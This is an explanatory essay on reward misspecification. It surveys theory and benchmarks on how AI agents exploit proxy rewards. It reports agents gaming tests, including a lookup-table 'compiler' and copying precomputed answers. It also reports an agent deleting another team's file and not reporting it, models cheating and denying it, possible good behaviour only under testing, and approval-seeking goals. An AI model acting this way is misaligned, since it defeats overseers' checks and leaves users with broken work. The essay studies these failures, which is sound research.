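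| Share of outcomes that are safe | Divergence | Information the proxy needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 bits | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 1 in a million | 9 bits | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2^1,000 | 499 bits | 62 gigabytes |
| 1 in 2^(16 trillion) | 1 terabyte | 1 billion terabytes |

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of rarity, so at this attainability the bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. The terabytes in the paper's example are the length of a description of one exact outcome, but the theorem uses the length of the shortest hint that picks out *some* safe outcome. The two lengths are close only if nearly every detail of the record matters. If a terabyte-long record is safe whenever a particular thousand bits of it are right, the third row applies and the total is 62 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Much lower attainability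 would also make the bound prohibitive, since halving p doubles the total.

A proxy that meets the bound could still be unsafe, because the theorem gives only the minimum information a safe objective needs. For example, half a gigabyte of detail about people's taste in music would meet the bound but wouldn't protect the grid.

### Where the bits could come from

A rater who chooses between two answers supplies at most one bit, so it would take at least 4 billion choices to supply the 4 billion bits that even the modest version of the bound requires. The standard method that Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* used 200,000 choices, a 20,000th of that number, so ratings alone can't supply enough information.

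Pretraining is another source of information. The reward models in that experiment started out as a pretrained language model, so they carried over whatever it had learned from human writing about what people like, fear and regret. In the paper's formal account, this knowledge counts towards the bits, as does anything else that depends on the true reward and shapes the proxy. One could instead treat it as background that the agent has before the designer conveys anything. An objective drawn from that background should beat an arbitrary one, which raises the baseline and lowers the bound. Pretraining helps on either reading, but the same knowledge can't both count towards the bits and lower the bound. It is unclear how much it helps, because most writing concerns everyday events, while the theorem concerns outcomes that perhaps only a very capable agent could reach.

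### How far one judgement carries over to another

Theorem 1 treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent draws, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, even one that differs by a single timestamp. This is the least realistic assumption in the proof, and it accounts for much of the bound's size because it requires the designer to supply information separately for every entry in the contingency plan.

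Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, different cells have independent rewards, and the agent knows which outcomes belong to which cell. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance that at least one outcome in a cell is attainable. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63 per cent. With a divergence of 4 bits, the bound drops from 4 million bits to about 6.

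Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy doubt that generalisation helps this much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In their example, the environment has no randomness, and any environment that allows one outcome in a cell allows all of them. The cell is therefore no more attainable than any single outcome in it, so the bound stays at 4 million bits.

Real cases probably include both patterns. If the agent can't get into the grid's control software, it can't reach any record in which it repairs that software. But whether a test finishes at 10:02 or 10:03 depends on details of the computer, so one of those records is usually attainable when the other isn't. Grouping the two shortens the plan without losing anything people care about. However, Theorem 2 doesn't count the information needed to specify the cells, and describing the exact boundary of "the grid is safe" could take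 many bits. The paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

Both theorems also assume that the set of attainable outcomes gives no information about which outcomes are good. Engineers try to make this assumption false, for example by installing a mechanical breaker that no software can override, which puts some bad outcomes out of reach and leaves most good ones attainable.

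The agent in the theorems is also a perfect maximiser. Maier and colleagues point out that limits on what a model can represent, on its data and on the training procedure keep trained models from fully satisfying their objectives. Developers also usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so the released model is no longer explicitly optimising the reward. Some researchers worry that it may still behave as though it were. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work.

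### Scoring actions instead of outcomes

The bound applies only to objectives that score outcomes. An objective can also score actions, for example by deducting a point for any command that changes a safety threshold, whatever happens afterwards. This rule needs no contingency plan, because the same deduction applies in every environment. The designer has to recognise a bad action but doesn't have to know which outcomes will be attainable.

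Developers can combine the two kinds of score. *RLVP* (2026) describes training that rewards the outcome and penalises destructive actions along the way. This cut destructive actions to a sixth of the number seen with training on outcomes alone. The agent also issued more productive commands overall, so it hadn't simply become passive. The method requires a penalty tied to a concrete action that software can verify, and an outcome reward that remains the main incentive. The agent must also earn credit for the permitted alternative, which must be easy to find early in training and hard to game.

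Rules about actions cover only the actions somebody thought to name. An agent that loses points for changing the thresholds might recalibrate the sensors instead. If it also gives great weight to the outage count, each new rule becomes another obstacle to plan around. Rules therefore protect best when the agent gives little weight to the distant result, as with a system that only carries out instructions. The distinction between scoring actions and scoring outcomes can also blur, because if the outcome includes a log of every command, a score for outcomes can penalise a command. The theorem rules out a safe proxy that contains little information and leaves a highly capable agent free to use any means.

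### What a little optimisation can do

A poor proxy can still be useful under light pressure. The paper's third theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", starts from the plans that look equally good to someone without information. The agent first chooses among them at random, then shifts towards those with a higher expected proxy reward f(π). Its chance of choosing plan π is proportional to

e^(λf(π))

where λ is the optimisation pressure. At zero pressure the choice is random, and at very high pressure the agent almost always takes the top scorer.

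Suppose there are 1,000 plans. Of these, 900 have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 0. Another 99 are excellent, with a true value and a proxy score of 1. The remaining plan is a catastrophe with a true value of 0, but the proxy gives it a score of 2.

| Pressure λ | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | below 0.01 |

Light pressure helps because the excellent plans greatly outnumber the catastrophic one. Heavier pressure outweighs that advantage in numbers.

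For any limit on the number of bits, however small, some proxy within that limit and some pressure above zero do better than acting without information, provided only that the equally promising plans sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy that adds independent noise to a faint copy of the true reward. It shows that slightly increasing the pressure from zero raises the expected true value, and that this value rises faster the more the plans differ.

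The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists. A proxy whose errors favour bad plans could do harm from the start, and the theorem does not show developers where the peak is. The paper describes low pressure as a limit on capabilities, but the formula limits how far the agent's behaviour may move from its starting point. The agent still knows its environment perfectly, so in principle a very knowledgeable agent could also satisfy the limit.

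### Staying close to a base model

Developers of language models already limit pressure in this way by penalising a model for drifting from where it started, but some have begun to drop the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the dominant method of training models to reason includes the penalty, but that some researchers now consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for such training, omits it on the grounds that a reasoning model will move far from its starting point anyway. The penalty therefore interferes with the training that makes models more capable.

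The evidence on whether the penalty works is mixed. In *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trained agents to operate software through its graphical interface, a small penalty made training more stable and offline test scores more predictive of success on real tasks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a language model to score well with a weak AI judge, using four penalty strengths, the largest a hundred times the smallest. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every strength.

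*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble from more advanced agents. A base model that has learned to imitate people can't reliably predict what they would do in an unprecedented situation, so it must assign some probability to actions they would never take. If it assigns such an action a probability of 1 per cent, an agent that always takes the action incurs a penalty of only log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, which a very high reward may outweigh.

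Cohen and colleagues proved that after a simple event with no precedent, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while incurring only a small penalty. The limit on that penalty doesn't depend on how safe the imitated people were. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. Their proof applies to an idealised imitator that no computer could run, but they also trained a language model to stay close to an open model, Mixtral, and found that it exploited the same weakness. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and they consider current systems too weak to show the full failure.

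Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, respond by making the agent cautious about anything new. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out assigning some probability to a large loss, L. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and could, by its own estimate, lose L. If L is 1,000 and a scheme offers a reward of 1 with a 1 per cent risk of the loss, the scheme's expected value is about −9, so the agent keeps using familiar strategies. When it estimates that even its best plan is worth less than −1, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person.

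Ebtekar and Cohen proved that such an agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time. They also proved that its own optimising never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. If the mentors are safe, this protects people without requiring a full account of what they value. But the agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly, and the guarantee doesn't cover dangers that take a long description to specify.

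Stopping training early also limits pressure, because the agent learns less about its environment. Like the penalty, this gives up some of the value a more capable system could provide. Skalse and colleagues similarly concluded from their own theorem that developers must restrict the available policies, limit optimisation or look for methods that don't optimise a reward at all.

### Learning preferences during use

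The theorems assume that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest updating the proxy during use instead. The designer could give feedback on the agent's actions, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie aware of its uncertainty could have asked whether he meant food as well.

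In the toy case, a friend who phones from the restaurant needs advice about only one menu, which takes 4 bits instead of 40. With a billion groups of outcomes, waiting to see which group is attainable reduces the information needed from 4 billion bits to 4. The paper does not prove a similar reduction for realistic settings, and the reduction depends on the agent asking before it does something irreversible.

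Asghari and colleagues provide some evidence that learning during use is practical. Their method updates the reward model as choices arrive and asks for comparisons where the model is most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a standard method that used 200,000, and they extrapolate that a million choices would match a billion used the standard way. The choices came from a large reward model trained on real human feedback rather than from people, so the experiment tested how quickly a system can learn a fixed set of preferences. It did not test whether people can judge unfamiliar plans. They expect that people will find comparisons too hard as answers grow more complex, and suggest that AI systems could help by explaining why one answer is better. Checking an explanation may be easier for a person than comparing two long plans, but the designer would then rely on another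 AI system's account of those plans.

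## Whether stronger systems exploit proxies more

In the theorems on proxies, a more capable agent is one that pushes the proxy higher. Actual AI systems become more capable in several ways, and arguments about premise 2 often don't distinguish between them. *General ability* is how well a system understands and carries out many kinds of task. The *amount of optimisation* is how much training or search goes into raising one score. The *length and freedom of the task* is how many steps the system takes, and how much it can alter, before anyone checks the result.

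Drilling on past papers for months can raise a student's exam mark without teaching the subject, and taking the exam home unsupervised gives the student more chances to cheat, though a clever student has less need to. AI systems could likewise differ in general ability, in how much training they get on a proxy, and in their opportunities to exploit it, so each of these needs its own evidence.

### More optimisation of one score

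In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect of optimising a language model for a proxy. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the larger model's choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model for one proxy's scores and tracked the gold scores of its answers.

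They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and d measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it.

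Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Since d² is roughly ln n − 1, the gain peaks at about 150 answers per question and returns to zero at about 24 million. These values of α and β are invented, but the best-of-n formula has been tested on real data. Gao and colleagues settled on it using data from up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000.

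Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data for the proxy also helped, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work found no explicit law for this effect. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh ratings k times during training adds βd log k to the gold score. This supports the earlier remedy of replacing the proxy before it fails.

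*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It treated GPT-4's verdicts as the ground truth. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports the general shape more strongly than the exact equation.

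Performance on the real task can fall even more steeply when the proxy is a set of automatic tests. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained open models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that contained three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass any comparison with the right answer by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. By the end of training, the pass rate on the incomplete tests had reached 86 per cent. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent around step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent.

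More search can have a similar effect without further training. In an early study in an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of each program on its own, and the real goal was the speed of a full training run that used it. After 10 steps of search, 26 per cent of the tasks showed a gain on the proxy and none on the real goal. After 100 steps, 58 per cent did. Some of the increase may have occurred because more programs had become faster on the proxy by then, but most of the extra search evidently did not help the full training run.

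### More able systems

Two papers from 2022 seem to disagree about what happens when the system itself gets larger. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and with four of those five it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

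In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp permanently, so it never completed its commute. Stopping can produce a higher average speed than merging. Suppose ten cars on the motorway have to slow from 100 to 80 km/h to let one car in. The average speed of all eleven is then 80 km/h. If the car on the ramp stops instead, the other ten stay at 100 km/h and the average is about 91 km/h.

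Abrupt shifts are a problem for testing, because a developer who tried only the small networks would have had no warning. But the number of failures depends partly on how Pan and colleagues defined the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure only because the true reward also included the political damage from imposing restrictions before illness was visible. In one version of the video game, more able agents did better on both the proxy and the true reward.

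Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the size of the language model made almost no difference to overoptimisation. They compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers from the start and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They also warned that neither model was powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas might break down for one that was.

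The two results are consistent if we distinguish general ability from optimisation. The agents that Pan and colleagues trained began with no knowledge of roads or commuters, and a larger network mainly gave them more ways to raise the score. A larger language model also starts with better knowledge of what people mean by a good answer, so the extra size can improve its performance on the intended goal as well as on the proxy.

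Recent tests of coding agents support this distinction. Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench from 30 programming tasks, ranging from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A second, hidden set combines the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The reward hacking gap is

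Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden tests, so they had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden results. None of the gaps disappeared, and some were large even for leading systems. Anthropic's Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under each of three search strategies.

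The gap includes failures of any cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead looked specifically for shortcuts. Thirteen models worked on data processing, log analysis, code optimisation and file reconstruction in an isolated computing environment. Every task could be solved honestly. Software then searched the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, such as editing the scoring code or inventing intermediate results. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a folder of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, while an honest solution takes about eight. Nobody had told the models to stay out of that folder, so it is debatable whether every case counts as cheating.

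| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Exploit rate (%) | Exploit rate on harder versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but o3 exploited the set-up in about one run in eight and Opus never did. General ability can't explain that difference, so Thaman compared two models with the same architecture and pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from worked examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone. V3's exploit rate was 0.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6), and R1-Zero's was 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four task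 families.

This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning itself encourages exploits, but it compares two finished products whose later training differed in more than one respect, so Thaman calls the result an association. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed the same pattern, with higher exploit rates in those that relied more heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning. But the Claude 4.5 models, which also went through reinforcement learning as part of a broader programme of training for safety and helpfulness, had the lowest rates of all. Exploit rates therefore seem to depend a great deal on what developers reward and what else they train for.

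The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found no clear link between ability and cheating when it tested newer models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, across 475 runs per model, three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent.

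Greater ability doesn't reliably increase or prevent the exploitation of proxies. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid puzzles from 2017 into text. They trained four sizes of one open model (1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) on a visible reward, and used a hidden score to measure how well the models did what the designers wanted. Before training, all four did badly on both measures and didn't show the gap between the two that appeared later.

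In one puzzle, a simplified boat race, the agent should complete laps and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. All four model sizes learned to step on and off a single arrow instead. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward reached about 22, while the hidden score ended near zero out of a possible 45 to 50. In another puzzle, taking a shortcut loses visible points only while a supervisor is present. The 7-billion model reached about 25 visible and 10 hidden points in its two better runs, and the 14-billion model reached about 40 and 25. The larger model came closer to what the designers wanted, but the visible reward exceeded the hidden score by about 15 points for both models.

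Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to a lack of exploration. The models find a nearby reward at once, and training reinforces that behaviour before they have tried anything better. More detailed feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory of past moves didn't fix the problem.

The boat puzzle is weak evidence about optimisation pressure, however, because completing laps earns about as much visible reward as stepping back and forth. The much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had not been trained on the puzzle or told its aim, completed laps and scored 24 visible and 48 hidden points. GPT-5-mini, also not trained on the puzzle, got stuck in the same sort of loop as the small models. The study can't show what further scaling would do, because 14 billion parameters is small by current standards and the runs at that size stopped early on both puzzles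 for lack of money.

### Longer and freer tasks

The length of a task has a clearer effect. In Zhao and colleagues' SpecBench, the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks of under 10,000 lines. Among those of over 25,000 lines, it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. But program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs were hard to get right, and some long ones divided neatly into independent parts.

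Zhao and colleagues explain the trend by the number of ways features can interact. Ten features make 45 pairs, and 100 features make 4,950. The short tasks averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, while the long ones averaged 45,600 lines and only 54 visible tests, so the number of tests fell from about one per 100 lines to one per 840. The tests were therefore a much weaker proxy in the long tasks, and the benchmark can't separate this from the effect of length itself. The two may well go together in practice, since people turn to coding agents partly because they can't check that much code themselves.

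More search did not reliably close the gap. As agents kept revising their programs against the visible tests, the worst gaps grew in several settings. When the search strategy kept the best version so far, the typical gap stayed roughly flat.

Thaman also found that exploits became more common in longer chains of tasks, with a sharp rise at five steps and little change after that. An agent can check its own work on the first four steps, but the grader checks the fifth against data the agent can't see. The sharp rise may therefore have less to do with the number of steps than with the agent's inability to check its work.

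Making the tasks harder to solve honestly also raised the exploit rate in all 13 models. The harder versions had the same shortcuts but more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, and a typical honest solution took 23 actions instead of 12. For Claude Opus 4.5, the increase from 0 to 1.2 per cent is too small to be statistically significant on its own, but chance is very unlikely to have produced an increase in every model.

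Restricting the agent's freedom, by contrast, reduced exploits. When Thaman blocked access to the grader's files, protected the scoring code and checked each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of completed tasks barely changed. Instructions can also help, though less dependably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that a strict warning cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but in four models one of the warnings increased it.

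### Gaming or lack of skill

An agent whose program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may have gamed the tests, or it may not have been capable of doing the task. Zhao and colleagues define any drop in score from the visible to the hidden tests as reward hacking, because the hidden tests add no new requirements and a reference program passes both sets. But the reference program shows only that the task is possible, not that a particular model could have done it.

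Their examples include both kinds of failure. In one run, OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. It ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and produced a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the table scored higher. In this case, optimising for the proxy, the visible test score, made the result worse.

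Cases as clear as this were rare. More often, an agent wrote pieces of code that worked individually but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this was not deliberate.

One way to tell the explanations apart is to show the agent tests like the hidden ones. If it has the skill and lacked only a reason to use it, the gap should shrink. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task as the agent struggled with a larger set of demands, and barely changed on several others. The first result suggests that the agent had been working only to pass the tests it could see, while the others look more like a lack of skill. Stronger models also tend to have smaller gaps, which fits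 a lack of skill too, since better programmers write programs whose parts work together.

Careful human supervision doesn't remove the ambiguity. Under continuous human guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that passed a widely used collection of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The original collection contained only valid programs, so the developers had measured something slightly different from what they wanted, which could produce this result without any cheating.

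Direct evidence of reward hacking is therefore better than a failed test. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests improved detection very little, while an AI judge that read the code did very well in clear cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in ordinary computing tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

The cause of the failure hardly matters for premise 2, because in either case the visible score has stopped tracking whether the software works. It matters a great deal for premise 3, because a lookup table is at least some evidence that the agent was aiming for the test result, while a clumsy database reveals almost nothing about its goals.

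### What a low cheating rate shows

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

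Cheating in this test includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models, so its low rate is evidence against the idea that more capable models inevitably cheat more. But an average can hide a much higher rate in one scenario. A model that cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8 per cent.

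A more serious doubt is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic on this kind of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from learning them in training, but a model can still notice that a situation looks artificial. If a model recognised 95 per cent of tests and behaved perfectly in those, but cheated 16 per cent of the time when it thought the work was real, its measured cheating rate would be 0.8 per cent.

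There is no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves like this, and recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. The models in AISI's study had clear signs that they were solving a puzzle, and all of them still tried to cheat. A model might even behave worse if it believes nothing is at stake. Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle the question, because AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and said it was wrong less than half the time.

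A model that rarely cheats may still know how to, and may do so more often under other conditions. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model from the faulty tests to the complete ones, it largely stopped cheating. Yet it could still explain how to exploit a faulty test, and it quickly resumed cheating once they restored the faulty reward. Seeing another agent cheat successfully can also lead a model to cheat. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94 per cent of them cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

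A rate of 0.8 per cent is therefore good evidence about how a model behaves alone in situations like those 25 scenarios, but weaker evidence about work that looks very different. It can't rule out that the model is disposed to pursue the score.

### Which version of premise 2 the data support

The data support premise 2 as a claim about optimisation. If a proxy has errors that a system can find, optimising the proxy harder often improves the real result for a while and then makes it worse. Long tasks with few checks give the system more of these errors to find. This doesn't always happen, since four of the nine proxies Pan and colleagues tested did no harm at any model size they tried.

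The data don't support the broader claim that more able systems exploit proxies more often. A defender of that claim could reply that developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, so ability and optimisation grow together, as they did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That is a reason to worry about how developers train models, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are both able models with low measured rates of exploiting proxies.

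The harm from cheating depends on which tasks are affected and whether anyone notices, as well as on how often it happens. AISI points out that more capable models may find exploits that are harder to detect and more damaging, even if the rate of cheating stays the same. A model that cheats on 0.8 per cent of tasks still cheats about 8,000 times in a million.

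## How a trained system's goals can differ from what was rewarded

Premise 3 is about what a model steers towards, but a cheating rate only measures what it does. A model that has never cheated could still have a goal its developers didn't intend, because training responds to behaviour and not directly to goals.

When an answer scores well, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever internal process produced it. If two different processes would have produced the same answer, both would get the same score, so the score can't determine which one is strengthened.

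Suppose a company wants an assistant that aims to make its users better off. It could instead get one that aims for approval from whoever rates its answers. If a user asks why a spreadsheet shows the wrong total, either assistant will find the faulty formula, since a correct answer helps the user and pleases the rater. If a user wants comments on a business plan with an obvious flaw, either will point it out, because the rater would notice if it didn't. The company couldn't work out which assistant it has from examples like these, however many it collected.

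An assistant that wants to help and one that wants approval behave differently when the response that wins approval is not the most helpful one. If the rater wrongly believes that a supplement cures insomnia, the helpful assistant disagrees and loses points, while the approval-seeker agrees. If a plan looks excellent today but will fail in a year, only the helpful assistant has a reason to say so. If nobody will rate the conversation, the approval-seeker has no reason to make an effort. Only the approval-seeker would have a motive to deceive the rater or alter the record of its scores if it could.

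Some of these situations may never occur in training, but mistaken raters do, and they make the system more likely to end up seeking approval. The blogger simonskade, in *[Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, works through this with an imaginary chatbot. One part of the chatbot proposes a reply, another predicts how the user will respond, and a third, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the second part's internal workings. The critic might learn to mark down any reply that conflicts with what the system represents as true. That would predict reward fairly well, because people punish falsehoods they notice. But a system that predicts users must also keep track of what they believe, and marking down replies that conflict with those beliefs predicts reward better. It correctly predicts the reward for falsehoods that users don't notice and for truths that they wrongly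 reject. The two comparisons are about equally complex, so honesty has no advantage in simplicity to offset its less accurate predictions.

A small calculation shows how much such a tilt can matter. Give each candidate goal a weight

w = s × e^(λm)

where s is how readily the network would acquire the goal without the reward, m is the goal's average score, and λ is the optimisation pressure. Suppose raters misjudge 2 per cent of answers, so that helpfulness averages 0.98 and approval-seeking averages 1. Suppose also that helpfulness starts with a tenfold advantage, perhaps because the model has read so much human writing. At a pressure of 50, helpfulness is still ahead by 3.7 to 1. The two draw level at about 115, and at 200 approval-seeking leads by 5.5 to 1.

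These numbers are invented, and training doesn't choose between ready-made goals. But much of the disagreement over premise 3 is about the quantities in this formula: how large a head start the intended goal has, how often the reward favours something else, and how long developers keep training. simonskade stresses that current language models differ from the imaginary chatbot, whose critic starts from nothing. Language models start from human reasoning, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice, though further reinforcement learning may gradually remove this advantage.

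### When the coin moves

A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward contains no mistakes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which it runs and jumps past monsters and pits. Software generated many different levels, but during training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it.

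When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still jumped the gaps and avoided the monsters, but it often ran to the end of the level instead of going to the coin. If it had fallen into a pit, that would have been an ordinary loss of skill. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reserves the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where a model behaves competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

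In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good policy. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, treating them as an end in themselves rather than a means of opening chests.

Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure in CoinRun much rarer. This fix was easy because the researchers knew which two goals to separate and could write a reward that was correct wherever the coin was. To separate helpfulness from approval-seeking, developers need examples in which the rater is wrong but the reward is right. They can build some of these, for instance by recruiting raters who hold a known misconception and scoring the answers against the facts, but they can't do this for work that nobody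 can judge.

The CoinRun agent was also a long way from a dangerous AI. It had never encountered language and could not have known what a coin was for. Its "goal" may have been only a habit of moving right.

### Systems that search for themselves

Three years earlier, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked when a trained system would have a goal in a stronger sense. They pointed out that something can be the product of optimisation without optimising anything itself. Engineers have refined the bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap doesn't consider different ways of doing so. A chess program, by contrast, searches through possible moves and compares them using a measure of how good the resulting positions are.

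*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a trained system a *mesa-optimiser* if it searches among possible actions or plans and ranks them by an objective represented inside it. Training might produce such a system because search is compact. A table listing the best move for every chess position would be impossibly large, whereas a program that looks ahead and evaluates positions is short. As tasks become more varied, a network has less room to store a separate response to each and gains more from a general method of finding responses.

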